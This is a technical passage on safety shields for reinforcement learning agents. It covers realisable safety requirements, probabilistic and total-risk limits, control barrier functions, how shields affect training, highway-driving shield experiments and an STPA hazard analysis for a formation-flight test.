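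A safety requirement is realisable if the system can meet it whatever the environment does, which means that a safe action must exist at every step. Alshiekh and colleagues include this condition in their definition of a correct shield. If a requirement is unrealisable, *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* suggests lowering it where possible.

A lower requirement seems reasonable for the cart, because a person who walks up to a stationary cart is in much less danger than one the cart approaches. The analyst can restate the hazard as the cart moving during a step that ends with a gap of less than 1 m, so that stopping is always allowed. At a new speed of 1 m/s, the cart and the person together close 2 m in the next second and must leave 1 m, so the gap must be at least 3 m. At 2 m/s, they close 3 m and must leave the 3 m gap required for the cart to slow to 1 m/s, so the gap must be at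 least 6 m.

This rule also prevents the earlier collision in which the cart held 2 m/s at a gap of 4 m while the person walked towards it. The shield now makes the cart brake at 4 m. The gap falls to 2 m, and the cart then stops.

*Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (2016) uses the term "passive safety" for a similar standard, under which a collision can happen only if a moving obstacle runs into a stopped robot. But the robot may stop where the other party can't avoid it. A stricter version, "passive friendly safety", also requires the robot to leave others enough room to stop. If a nurse is pushing a hospital bed that needs 2 m to stop, each step in which the cart moves has to end with a gap of at least 2 m. The cart then needs a gap of 4 m at 1 m/s and 7 m at 2 m/s. The engineers have to make assumptions about how quickly people react and how well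 they can brake.

The original version of the hazard ruled out any gap below 1 m, while the new one accepts that somebody may walk into a stationary cart and get hurt. The change is a technical fix, but the stakeholders who agreed on the list of losses should decide whether that risk is acceptable. A programmer who needs the algorithm to return an answer should not decide alone.

Testing cannot reliably show that a safe action always exists. *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Corsi and colleagues, 2024) describes a shield for a simulated robot that uses a laser scanner to navigate between obstacles. One group of rules prevented collisions, and another stopped the robot from going round in circles by forbidding it to repeat a recent action in the same place. Together, the rules could forbid every action. The researchers ran 500 test episodes with each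 of nine settings, which differed in how many past steps the shield stored and how finely it distinguished between actions. With the most steps stored and the finest distinctions, a permitted action was available throughout all 500 episodes. A mathematical check nevertheless showed that these rules were unrealisable, meaning that in some situation they permitted no action.

The check can be too strict because it covers every combination of sensor readings and remembered steps, including some that the shielded robot might never reach, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge. For safety work, a check that is too strict is better than one that is too lenient, although it may lead engineers to weaken a rule that would have caused no trouble.

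Even with a realisable rule, the cart can end up outside the safe set if something happens that the model left out. For example, somebody may step out of a doorway 1.5 m ahead while the cart is moving at 2 m/s. The shield needs a fallback action for such cases. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* suggests either a fixed command, such as braking or landing, or the safest available action.

### Limiting the risk when certainty is impossible

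Worst-case reasoning is too restrictive when equipment can fail. Suppose one brake command in ten has no effect. In the worst case, every brake command fails and a moving cart can never stop, so the shield must never let the cart set off. The shield can instead use probabilities to limit the risk of each action.

TempestPy, the shielding software that Pranger and Könighofer published in June 2026, computes the risk of taking action $a$ in state $s$ as

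$$\text{risk}(s,a) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\; p_{\min}(s', h-1).$$

Here $h$ is the number of steps the shield looks ahead, and $p_{\min}(s', h-1)$ is the lowest probability, over all policies, of reaching an unsafe state from $s'$ in the remaining $h-1$ steps. The formula therefore assumes the agent will act as safely as possible after this action. The shield allows the action if its risk is no higher than a chosen limit.

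Let the person stand still again, and let each brake command fail with probability 0.1, leaving the speed unchanged. The risks follow by working backwards from the states closest to the person:

- **Gap 1 m, speed 1 m/s:** Braking either stops the cart or fails and causes the hazard, so the risk is 0.1.
- **Gap 2 m, speed 1 m/s:** The brakes would have to fail twice in a row, so the risk is 0.01.
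- **Gap 1 m, speed 2 m/s:** The hazard is certain, so the risk is 1.
- **Gap 3 m, speed 2 m/s:** Braking leads to the second of these states with probability 0.9 and to the third with probability 0.1. The risk is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.109.

In the last state, every action exceeds the risk limit of 0.05. Braking is the least risky, as holding and accelerating both have a risk of 1. Pranger and Könighofer call such a state dangerous, and their shield permits only the least risky action there, so the agent must brake. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a slightly looser fallback that permits any action whose safety is close enough to that of the safest one.

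The limit also keeps the cart out of most such situations. Holding 2 m/s at a gap of 5 m would lead to the dangerous state, so the shield blocks it. At 6 m the risk is about 0.02, and the shield allows it. In whole metres, the cart now needs a gap of 6 m to travel at 2 m/s, compared with 4 m when the brakes always worked. It can still reach the dangerous state if it brakes at 5 m and the brakes fail. These figures assume that brake failures are independent. If a broken cable made every later attempt to brake fail, extra distance would help much less.

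TempestPy can also combine random and worst-case behaviour, for instance by treating the brakes as random and the person as an opponent. Neither TempestPy nor STPA can determine how much risk of an injury is acceptable, so somebody has to set that limit. The sample code's limit of 0.05 over 15 steps is only an illustration.

### How small risks add up

Limiting the risk of each action does not limit the total risk over many actions. Suppose the cart holds 2 m/s at a gap of 6 m once on every delivery. Each time, the risk is about 0.02, below the limit of 0.05. Over 100 deliveries, the chance of at least one hazard is about 87%.

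*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* accepts this drawback. In its example, the total risk over four steps should not exceed 0.1, and at each step the agent can choose a harmless action or one with a 0.1 chance of disaster. The shield allows the risky action every time, because the agent could still choose only harmless actions afterwards. An agent that takes the risky action four times has a 34% chance of disaster. The paper defends this choice because the alternative is hard to compute and tends to be too cautious, blocking actions because of earlier risks that did not lead to disaster. This is a fair point about efficiency, but an organisation that has promised to keep injuries below a certain number per year needs a limit on the total risk.

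Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) prove in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* that no shield can guarantee such a limit in general without sometimes interfering with a policy that already meets it. Suppose a coin toss sends the agent left or right, each side offers a harmless action and a fatal one, and the total probability of a fatal outcome must not exceed 0.5. A policy that chooses the fatal action on only one side meets the limit, but a policy that chooses it on both sides always ends in a fatal outcome. The shield can observe only which side the agent has landed on, not what the agent would have done on the other. It therefore has to block the fatal action on at least one side, which interferes with the acceptable policy that chooses the fatal action only on that side. If the limit is zero, the problem disappears, because the shield can block both fatal actions without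 interfering with any acceptable policy.

A shield can still guarantee the total limit if it sometimes interferes unnecessarily. Heck and colleagues build such shields from records of what the agent has done, adding permitted choices one at a time as long as the worst combination of them stays within the limit. They tested the method on a simulated drone whose agent ignored safety and had a 0.24 probability of crashing, above the limit of 0.2. A shield that judged each action separately allowed everything, so the probability stayed at 0.24. A worst-case shield reduced it to zero but allowed only 21% of the agent's choices. The new shield allowed 66% and kept the probability at the limit. For an agent that chose at random on the same task, however, the new shield allowed no more than the worst-case shield did.

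Another solution is to give the agent a risk budget. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court et al., 2025) adds to each state the expected cost that the agent may still incur, and updates it after every step. A cart that had used most of its budget at one doorway would have to be more careful at the next. The method gives a strict guarantee on the total probability of a violation, but the safety-related transition probabilities must be known. The shield also has more states and actions than the original problem, which may slow learning.

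### Barrier functions for continuous commands

The cart has only three speeds, so a computer can list its states. Many machines accept any speed or steering angle within a range, and engineers often use a control barrier function for these. *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) describes the safe set by a function $h(x)$ of the state $x$ that is zero or positive inside the set and negative outside. If the cart can set its speed directly and the person stands still, this function can be $h = g - 1$, where $g$ is the gap between them in metres.

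The shield allows a command $u$ only if

$$\dot h(x,u) \ge -\alpha\, h(x),$$

where $\dot h$ is the rate at which $h$ changes and $\alpha$ is a positive constant. (The general definition replaces $\alpha h$ with any strictly increasing function of $h$ that is zero when $h$ is zero.) Far from the edge of the safe set, $h$ may fall quickly. At the edge it may not fall at all, so the state never leaves the set.

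If the cart drives at speed $u$, the gap shrinks at that rate, so $\dot h = -u$. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the condition becomes $u \le 0.5(g-1)$. The speed limit is 1 m/s at a gap of 3 m, 0.5 m/s at 2 m, and 0.1 m/s at 1.2 m, so the cart slows smoothly and never quite reaches the 1 m line.

When the agent requests a command $u_{\text{des}}$ that breaks the condition, the shield makes the smallest correction that satisfies it:

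$$u_{\text{act}} = \arg\min_u \|u - u_{\text{des}}\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \dot h(x,u) \ge -\alpha\, h(x).$$

At 3 m, a request for 2 m/s therefore becomes 1 m/s, while a request for 0.8 m/s passes unchanged. If a disturbance has reduced the gap to 0.8 m, the formula gives a speed of at most −0.1 m/s, so the cart must reverse. Ames and colleagues regard this as a practical advantage because the condition brings the system back into the safe set after noise or a modelling error has pushed it out.

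A larger $\alpha$ lets the cart approach faster. With $\alpha = 1$, it could drive at 2 m/s when the gap is 3 m. But the theory assumes that the shield corrects the speed continuously. If the shield updates the speed only once a second, any $\alpha$ above 1 could carry the cart past the line before the next update.

A real cart can't set its speed instantly. Its motor and brakes control its acceleration, so $h = g - 1$ no longer works. The rate at which the gap shrinks depends on the present speed, so the condition does not restrict the acceleration command. Ames and colleagues describe a version that uses higher derivatives of $h$, and demonstrate it with a simulated two-legged robot walking on stepping stones. Another option is to include speed in the function. For a car following another, they use $h = D - \tau v$, where $D$ is the distance between the cars, $v$ is the following car's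 speed and $\tau$ is the minimum time between them. If $\tau$ is 2 seconds, a car following at 2 m/s must stay at least 4 m behind.

The brakes also have limited strength, so in some states the gap is acceptable now but will become too small even with full braking, just as in the step-by-step version. Ames and colleagues deal with this by choosing a backup manoeuvre, such as braking hard, and defining $h$ as the smallest safety margin that would occur if the manoeuvre started now. If the cart slows by 1 m/s every second, it needs $v^2/2$ metres to stop, so $h = g - 1 - v^2/2$. At 2 m/s, the gap must be at least 3 m. The step-by-step model required only 2 m because it assumed the speed drops at the start of each second.

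Choosing the nearest safe command can also help the agent finish its task. In Kim and colleagues' tests, an agent without access to its laser readings reached the target in 47% of runs when the shield substituted any permitted action, and in 69% when it chose one close to the agent's request. For well-trained agents, the difference was at most two percentage points, probably because they needed fewer corrections. About 1% of the blind agent's runs still ended in a collision, which Kim and colleagues attribute to obstacles that lay between the laser beams.

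### What the methods cost

Each method requires people to supply a model, and the cost of the calculation depends on what that model contains.

| Method | What people supply | Main computation |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case safe set | A finite model of everything that can happen next | Eliminating doomed states before use |
| Risk limit per action | The same model with probabilities, a time horizon and a limit | Computing the lowest achievable risks before use |
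| Limit on total risk | The same, plus a budget or records of the agent's choices | Keeping track of risk already taken |
| Barrier function | Equations of motion and a suitable function $h$ | Finding $h$, then a small optimisation at every step |

For small models, the computing time is negligible. Alshiekh and colleagues synthesised each of their shields in less than 7 seconds. In Heck and colleagues' tests, with models of up to 87,000 states, the initial calculation took under a second. The shields could then check about 700 to 3,000 actions per second, and the cart needs only one check per second.

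But the number of states grows quickly. If the cart's model divides a 20 m corridor into 10 cm steps, 200 gaps and three speeds give 600 states. Tracking a second person separately raises this to 120,000, and a third to 24 million. The best remedy is to leave out whatever doesn't affect safety. In a straight corridor only the nearest person matters, so one gap is enough if everybody moves in the same way. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* reports that current methods can handle billions of states, but that real applications may need far more. TempestPy lists every state individually, so it works only for small models. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) divides a large model into connected parts that computers can work on in parallel.

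Building the model often takes more effort than solving it. TempestPy users must write the model in PRISM, a specialised language, and supply a function that converts the agent's observations into states of the model. The software does this automatically only for its own collection of grid worlds. Modelling a hospital corridor would require somebody who understands both PRISM and the cart.

If the transition probabilities are unknown, engineers have to collect data. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* starts with a cautious shield and relaxes it as more samples narrow the uncertainty. *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (2026) estimates a safe set from data, using separate runs to enlarge the set and to certify it. The shield needs an initial safe set before the agent can start collecting data, so someone must already know a few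 safe actions.

The hard part of using a barrier function is finding $h$. Ames and colleagues give a search method for systems with polynomial equations, but it has to alternate between two sets of unknowns because no efficient solver can handle both at once. Simulating the backup manoeuvre avoids the search, but the calculation becomes difficult for systems with many variables. Once $h$ is known, engineers can write the solution as a formula if there is only one condition and the command has no limits. More complicated rules need a solver while the machine is running. Kim and colleagues give their solver a time limit for finding the nearest safe action, after which the shield uses a second solver to find any safe action. They list the time this takes as an unsolved problem. A cart moving at 2 m/s travels 40 cm during a solver delay of 0.2 seconds, so the gap has to include that distance.

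## How a shield steps in during training and in use

### One decision cycle

The cart's computer works out which commands are safe before the cart starts moving. After that, the shield only has to identify the current state once a second and look up the answer. In TempestPy, the software by Pranger and Könighofer, one cycle goes as follows:

1. The sensors produce an observation, such as a gap of 3.8 m, a speed of 2 m/s, a battery level of 60% and a delivery address.
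2. A translation function, which the user writes, turns the observation into a state of the shield's model. It drops the battery level and the address, which don't affect the rule, and rounds the gap to a whole metre.
3. The shield looks up the stored risk of each command in that state and compares it with the limit.
4. The agent chooses from the safe commands, or the shield replaces an unsafe choice, and the motor carries out the result.

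The translation is easy to get wrong. Rounding 3.8 m to the nearest metre gives 4 m, and at that distance the shield lets the cart hold 2 m/s. After the cart covers 2 m, it rolls another metre even if it brakes immediately, and ends up 0.8 m from the person. Rounding down to 3 m avoids this because the shield then makes the cart brake.

### Masking, replacing and correcting

Suppose the gap is 3 m and the speed is 1 m/s, so braking and holding are safe but accelerating is not. A half-trained agent brakes with probability 0.2, holds with probability 0.3 and accelerates with probability 0.5. The cart's behaviour depends on how the shield handles the unsafe command.

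| Method | Brake | Hold | Accelerate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shield | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Pre-shield | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Post-shield that always brakes | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Post-shield that picks the nearest safe command | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 |

A pre-shield gives the agent a mask that marks the commands it may currently choose, and the probabilities of those commands are scaled up to sum to one. The agent still makes the decision, but its learning algorithm has to support masking. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* names two common algorithms with masked versions: deep Q-learning, which estimates the long-run value of each action and picks the action with the highest, and proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which adjusts the probabilities of actions in small steps.

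A post-shield works with any learning algorithm because it sits between the agent and the environment. Replacing an unsafe action with the nearest safe one suits machines with continuous commands, such as a steering angle, because a finite mask cannot list every option. The barrier function does this by making the smallest correction needed for safety.

A post-shield also needs a fallback action. Besides a fixed action or the one with the lowest risk, Pranger and Könighofer suggest the safe action with the highest estimated value. A fixed action is the simplest, but it has to be safe wherever the shield might use it. Braking, for example, isn't safe for a cart carrying a loose load at 2 m/s. Choosing the safe action with the highest value disturbs the task least, and it is easy with Q-learning, as in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, because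 the agent already has a value for every action.

For continuous commands, the search for a nearby safe action can fail. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) limits the search to a fixed number of steps and then switches to a separately learned fallback policy. *Reducing Safety Interventions in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Thumm, Pelat and Althoff, 2023) uses a whole stopping manoeuvre as the fallback. Before each small time step, the shield checks that the robot could carry out one more step of its plan and then stop completely without a collision. If the check fails, the robot performs the stop that the shield verified one step earlier. A robot that starts from rest therefore always has a verified way to stop.

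### Which action should get the credit

When a post-shield steps in, the machine carries out a different action from the one the agent chose. For example, if the agent chose to accelerate, the shield might send a hold command instead, and the cart might then earn 1 point. The training data could credit that point to accelerating, to holding, or to accelerating after subtracting a penalty for triggering the shield.

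*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* recommends assigning the reward to the action that the shield carried out. If the reward is assigned to the action the agent proposed, the agent learns that accelerating 3 m from a person is as good as holding, which is true only while the shield is in place.

Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, show that crediting the agent's own choice does no lasting harm if the shield stays on. They treat the shield, written $\phi$, as part of the environment. Choosing action $a$ in state $s$ then has the effects and the reward of the action $\phi(s,a)$ that the shield lets through:

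$$P_\phi(s' \mid s,a) = P(s' \mid s, \phi(s,a)), \qquad r_\phi(s,a) = r(s, \phi(s,a)).$$

In this environment, accelerating at 3 m has the same effect as holding, so the record is accurate. Oh and colleagues prove that the best policy here, run behind the same shield, earns as much reward in the long run as the best policy that never breaks the rule. The shield doesn't change a safe policy's actions, so every safe policy earns the same reward with or without it. A safe policy could also match the reward an unsafe policy earns behind the shield by choosing the shield's replacement actions itself.

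The proof requires that training starts inside the safe set, that the shield blocks only actions leading out of that set, and that the shield never changes. It therefore doesn't cover a shield that adapts to new data during training.

The experiments in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues, 2022) are evidence against always crediting the agent with the executed action. The study trained 880 agents, ten per configuration, to balance a pendulum or dock a spacecraft in two or three dimensions. In one set of two-dimensional docking experiments with PPO, agents credited with their own chosen actions docked in 85% of test runs, or 88% with an added penalty. Agents credited with the executed action never docked, and the shield stepped in at almost every time step.

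Hamilton and colleagues suggest that the shield left these agents too little room to explore. Another likely reason is that PPO learns from actions sampled from its own policy, and the shield's actions came from outside that policy. The recommendation makes more sense for Q-learning, which can learn from actions from other sources. With soft actor-critic, which can also do this, crediting the executed action worked as well as the alternatives on the pendulum.

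### Whether the shield can come off after training

If the agent's own choice gets the credit, the agent has no reason to stop choosing to accelerate at 3 m, and a cart that lost its shield might do so. A pre-shield has a similar problem because the agent never tries the masked command in that state, so it never learns from training that the command is bad.

In 2023, Carr, Jansen and colleagues tested whether an agent could learn to do without its shield (*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*). They trained agents for 5,000 episodes with REINFORCE, an older algorithm, on six grid tasks in which the agent sees only part of its surroundings. In two of the settings, they kept the shield fully active for the first 1,000 episodes, then either switched it off at once or applied it with a steadily falling probability. An episode could contain at most one violation,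 and the violation counts are averages over the six tasks.

| Training | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield throughout | 0 | 0 |
| Shield switched off suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Shield switched off gradually | 27 | 5 |

Fading the shield out worked far better than removing it suddenly. During the fade, the agent occasionally experienced the penalty for an unsafe action while the shield still blocked most other unsafe actions. This deliberately lets some unsafe actions through, which is acceptable in a simulator but not in a corridor with people in it. Carr and colleagues recommend the method for shields that are too strict, where entering a forbidden state is unfortunate but not critical to safety.

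Hamilton and colleagues tested their agents with the shield on and off, and found that agents sometimes came to depend on it. In two-dimensional docking with PPO and a shield that simulated its backup manoeuvre, agents trained without a penalty docked in 92% of runs with the shield and 34% without it. When agents were penalised for triggering the shield, the drop was smaller, from 73% with it to 46% without it. In three dimensions, agents trained with the penalty did about as well either way, at 89% and 92%. On the pendulum, PPO agents credited with their own choices did equally well without the shield. Those credited with the executed action depended on it heavily, keeping the pendulum within its limits for only about 65 of 200 time steps on average without it. The outcome varied with the random seed even within one configuration.

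An agent can also depend on its shield without this showing in its success rate. One group of agents trained with a different shield, which used a safe set defined in advance, and with no penalty. They docked in 85% of runs with the shield and 83% without it, but without it they broke a speed limit on about 155 of the 230 time steps in an average run. Agents trained with the penalty broke one on about 1 step in 565.

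More recent work tends to keep the shield. *Turning Safety into Competence* calls using the same filter in training and deployment "critical", because the agent learns to avoid unnecessary overrides. *FAITH* (2026) found a lower return and slightly worse safety when the agent did not train through the filter. In *Learning When to Act* (2026), the agent also decides how long to wait before its next command, and longer waits reduce communication. Disabling both the shield's override and its penalty shortened the average wait from 0.385 to 0.266 seconds on a pendulum and from 0.281 to 0.222 seconds on a simulated quadrotor. The experiment didn't test them separately, so it doesn't show how much each contributed.

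The two groups of results are compatible. An agent can learn much of what its shield enforces, especially if training penalises interventions, but an agent that still commits five violations is not guaranteed to be safe. The cart's check takes a fraction of a second, so there is little reason to remove it.

### Training in TempestPy's grid worlds

Pranger and Könighofer compared PPO without a shield to masked PPO with a pre-shield, using five training runs for each setting. In the lava world, the shielded agents had few accidents because the shields kept them a minimum distance from the lava. A few accidents are to be expected even if the shield works perfectly, because both risk limits, 0.01 and 0.001, permit some risk.

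In their other world, the agent has to reach a goal without being caught by an opponent that patrols a fixed route. Its reward is 1 for reaching the goal, -1 for being caught and -0.01 for each step. Pranger and Könighofer computed this shield for an opponent that could move in the worst possible way, and set the risk limit to zero. The shielded agent quickly learned to reach the goal and avoided the opponent. The unshielded agent never learned to avoid it, and its reward stayed low.

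A shield can speed up learning because the agent survives long enough to find the reward. In one of Carr and colleagues' tasks, an unshielded agent that moved at random crashed after about 12 steps on average. With the shield, it could not crash and reached the goal after about 47 steps. However, the shield does not guide the agent towards the goal. In a harder task, an agent moving at random reached the goal about 1% of the time without a shield and only 8% with one.

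Claims of faster learning deserve some suspicion. When Hamilton and colleagues tried to replicate earlier studies of safe reinforcement learning, they found comparisons that favoured the safe methods, for instance by giving only those agents easier starting positions. Once they corrected for such differences, almost all the claimed improvement disappeared. Pranger and Könighofer's comparison is also uneven, though this is harder to avoid. The shield is built from a complete model of the grid, including the slip probabilities, while the unshielded agent has to learn all of this through trial and error, which includes falling into the lava.

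### Two shields on a simulated highway

The ABZ 2025 conference on formal methods set a shared task in which teams added a safety controller to trained driving agents in a highway simulator. One agent had learned to drive fast, keep right and avoid collisions. Another, the adversarial agent, had been rewarded for crashing.

Bombarda, Bonfanti and colleagues, in *Safety enforcement for autonomous driving on a simulated highway using Asmeta models@run.time*, built a post-shield that brakes when the car ahead is too close. The minimum distance comes from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a published mathematical model of safe driving:

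$$d = \left[v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a_{\max}\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r+\rho a_{\max})^2}{2\beta_{\min}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2\beta_{\max}}\right]_+$$

Here $v_r$ is the speed of the agent's car, $v_f$ the speed of the car ahead, and $\rho$ the response time. The first two terms give the distance the agent's car covers before it reacts if it accelerates as hard as it can ($a_{\max}$). The third is its stopping distance when braking at $\beta_{\min}$. The last is the stopping distance of the car ahead when it brakes as hard as possible ($\beta_{\max}$). The subscript plus sign means a negative result counts as zero.

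Bombarda and colleagues also tried a stricter rule, which always assumes that the agent's car is at top speed and the car ahead is standing still. A third version added a rule that speeds the car up when the road ahead is clear enough. Each setting had 50 runs of up to 100 simulated seconds. With a single lane and one decision per second, the averages were:

| Agent | Shield | Crashes in 50 runs | Distance | Commands changed |
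|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | None | 0 | 0.97 km | – |
| Ordinary | Strict distance | 0 | 0.08 km | 15% |
| Ordinary | RSS distance | 0 | 0.89 km | 21% |
| Ordinary | RSS distance, plus speeding up | 0 | 1.44 km | 40% |
| Adversarial | None | 50 | 0.08 km | – |
| Adversarial | Strict distance | 0 | 1.34 km | 63% |
| Adversarial | RSS distance | 0 | 1.47 km | 51% |

Over all settings, including a three-lane road and two decisions per second, the agents crashed in 210 of 400 runs without a shield and in 1 of 800 with one. Adversarial agents, which were trained to crash, accounted for 200 of the 210 crashes. The shield made a smaller but still clear improvement for the ordinary agent, which crashed in 10 of 100 three-lane runs without it and in none of 100 with it. The shield also worked on the adversarial agents, so it doesn't depend on a cooperative driver. The one crash with a shield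 happened because the simulator reports only the four nearest vehicles ahead, which hid a car in the agent's own lane until it was too late.

The shield's average computing time was at most about 6 seconds per run, or about 0.03 seconds for each of the run's 200 decisions. The car has half a second between decisions.

Tran, Hasegawa and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Decision-making Safety in AD Through Online Model Checking*, used the agent's ranking of its possible actions to choose the fallback. The shield works down the ranking until it finds an action that keeps the time to collision with every other vehicle at 2 seconds or more. It checks each action only as far as the next decision, which keeps the calculation short. They report that the shield prevented collisions with a minimal loss of driving efficiency.

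As with the cart, looking one decision ahead is safe only if the rule leaves enough room to stop. A car travelling at 30 m/s, 60 m from a stationary queue, would reach it in 2 seconds, but the car needs 90 m to stop if it brakes at 5 m/s². RSS includes the stopping distance, so it handles this case better.

Neither team reports using STPA. Bombarda and colleagues took both the requirement to avoid collisions and the suggestion to use RSS from the task's specification. Tran and colleagues took the 2-second limit from Japanese and United Nations guidance. These sources don't cover every command. On the three-lane road, Bombarda and colleagues' shield moves the car to the right whenever it detects no vehicle ahead in that lane. An STPA analyst who asked when changing lanes is unsafe would probably think of a car coming up from behind.

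### Whether shields make agents too cautious

Oh and colleagues proved that a shield that blocks only what it must does not reduce long-run performance below that of the best safe policy. This partly addresses the common complaint that shields reduce performance too much. They also trained a simulated car to reach a goal among pillars or to drive in circles inside a walled area, with five random seeds per method. Before allowing an action, one of their shields simulated it and checked that the car could still stop safely afterwards. The car never broke a rule during training, and its final reward matched or exceeded that of agents trained without a shield.

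A shield that allows no risk can lower an agent's reward. In the windy drone test from *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a shield with a risk limit of zero sent the drone all the way round a building, which lowered its final reward. Limits of 0.03 and 0.05 let it fly between the buildings at a slightly greater distance from the walls, and those agents learned faster and earned more reward than the agent with no shield. Whoever sets the limit is explicitly choosing how much speed to give up for safety.

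In the highway tests with one decision per second, the strict rule only partly explains the largest drop in distance, from 0.97 km to 0.08 km. The shield braked early, and the car ahead drove out of range. With no vehicle to measure, the shield stopped intervening, and the agent then slowed to a halt on its own. The adversarial agent kept accelerating and covered 1.34 km under the same rule. The gain to 1.44 km also had more than one cause, because the shield was overriding safe commands to make the car go faster. Since the shield was doing part of the driving, the extra distance is not evidence that safety rules reduce performance only slightly.

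A shield that is cautious because its model is uncertain can become less cautious with more data. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* reports that its shielded agents recover a strong return as the number of samples grows.

Interventions can also cause problems. An emergency stop can startle people, strain a robot's joints and take time to recover from. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025) criticises shields that wait until the agent is about to do something unsafe, because they can force it into safe but poor behaviour. Yet Hamilton and colleagues found that shields which switch to a backup controller at the last moment eventually produced better agents than shields which make small early corrections, and they attribute this to the greater freedom to explore. A late shield may therefore suit training in simulation, while an earlier one may suit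 a machine working among people.

Penalising interventions can reduce them, but the penalty is hard to set. In one of Thumm and colleagues' tests, a penalty of 0.01 had no effect on how often the agent triggered the shield. With a penalty of 0.1, the agent avoided the shield above all else and did much worse at its task.

Their alternative is to check the agent's whole action, and a stop after it, before the robot starts to move. If the check fails, the software looks for another action, either at random or close to the original. They tested this on a simulated robot arm working near a person. The share of steps with an emergency stop fell from 2.5% to about 0.25%. Random replacements did not reduce performance, and nearby ones reduced it slightly. In simpler navigation tasks, random replacement helped less because it often failed to find a verified action. The 0.25% counts only emergency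 stops, not the replaced actions that prevented them, so the software overrode the agent in more than 0.25% of steps.

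## Two designs taken from hazard analysis to runtime protection

Few published designs start from STPA and end with a runtime safeguard for a learned component. The most detailed is for Have Leash, a hypothetical flight test in which a reinforcement learning agent flies a wingman aircraft into formation with a piloted lead aircraft. Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues (2022) carried out the analysis for the US Air Force Research Laboratory before anyone had built the system, and they report it in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network*.

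The wingman stands in for an uncrewed aircraft but carries a safety pilot and a test engineer. The team considered two test aircraft, a Learjet and the X-62A VISTA, a modified F-16 that can imitate the handling of other aircraft. The agent has to fly the wingman to a set distance and angle from the lead and hold it there for a minimum time. A shield corrects the agent's commands to prevent a collision and keep the wingman inside a geofence, a boundary drawn on the map. The lead can be simulated at first, so the team can test the shield without the risk of hitting a real aircraft. The team also planned to fly agents trained with and without the shield, which would have produced flight data on the effect of training with a shield, a question researchers have mostly studied in simulation.

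### Five accidents and six hazards

Hobbs and colleagues use the older word "accident" for a loss, and list five:

- **A1:** A person dies or suffers an injury.
- **A2:** Property on the ground suffers damage.
- **A3:** The aircraft suffers damage or destruction.
- **A4:** The aircraft faces the consequences of entering prohibited airspace.
- **A5:** The mission does not achieve its goals.

The six hazards trace back to these accidents.

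| Hazard | Accidents |
|---|---|
| H1: The aircraft violates minimum separation from other aircraft or terrain. | A1, A2, A3 |
| H2: The aircraft loses control. | A1, A2, A3 |
| H3: The aircraft leaves the permitted airspace. | A1, A2, A3, A4 |
| H4: The aircraft makes an excessively aggressive manoeuvre. | A1, A2, A3 |
| H5: The aircraft does not keep its data until the team can collect it. | A5 |
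| H6: The aircraft does not carry out the planned operations. | A5 |

Hazard H4 applies to the shield's corrections as well as to the agent's flying. It comes from the requirements for the F-16's automatic ground collision avoidance system, whose recovery manoeuvre must not harm the pilot or the aircraft.

With A5 included, an unnecessary intervention also counts as unsafe. If a safeguard ends a test early, the crew has to fly it again and face the risks of another flight.

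### From minimum separation to a distance formula

The chain for a collision runs as follows:

1. **Accident and hazard:** A person dies (A1) because the wingman violates minimum separation (H1).
2. **System-level constraint:** The aircraft must satisfy the minimum separation requirements.
3. **Unsafe control action:** The agent gives a command that would cause a loss of safe separation.
4. **Loss scenario:** The agent's training did not take the safety constraints into account.
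5. **Requirement on the agent:** The developers must train it with penalties, with the shield active, or both.
6. **Requirement on the shield:** If the agent's command would violate safe separation, the shield must correct it.

The separation rule itself is

$$\sqrt{x^2 + y^2 + z^2} \ge d_{\min}.$$

Here $x$, $y$ and $z$ measure how far the wingman is east of, north of and above the lead, and $d_{\min}$ is the minimum distance, for which Hobbs and colleagues give no value. Suppose it is 500 feet, and the wingman is 300 feet east of the lead, 600 feet south and 200 feet below. The distance between them is 700 feet, so the rule holds with 200 feet to spare.

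Because the formula ignores how fast the aircraft are closing, the shield has to keep the wingman in a safe set, just as the cart's shield does for the cart. The paper gives the general method, a control barrier function, but not the particular function for these aircraft. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-Wing Aircraft With Control Barrier Functions*, by Molnar, Kannan and colleagues, later constructed such functions and tested them in simulation. The team, which included two of the Have Leash authors, built a shield that could avoid other aircraft without crossing a geofence.

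H1 covers other aircraft and terrain, but the only other object in the formula is the lead. The team deals with terrain by setting a minimum altitude for the test. If a stray aircraft comes close, the safety pilot takes over until it has gone. These arrangements are sensible on a test range, but an engineer who reused the shield elsewhere would have to replace them.

### Three layers of protection

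| Layer | What it monitors | How it responds |
|---|---|---|
| Shield | Distance to the lead and to the geofence | Changes the agent's command as little as possible |
| Envelope monitor | Flight variables such as airspeed, angle of attack, roll rate and g-load | Switches control to the safety pilot |
| Safety pilot | The instruments, the view outside and the soft constraints described below | Takes control |

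The agent's command passes through the shield to a control selector. The selector also receives the safety pilot's commands at all times, and a signal from the envelope monitor determines which commands it sends to the aircraft.

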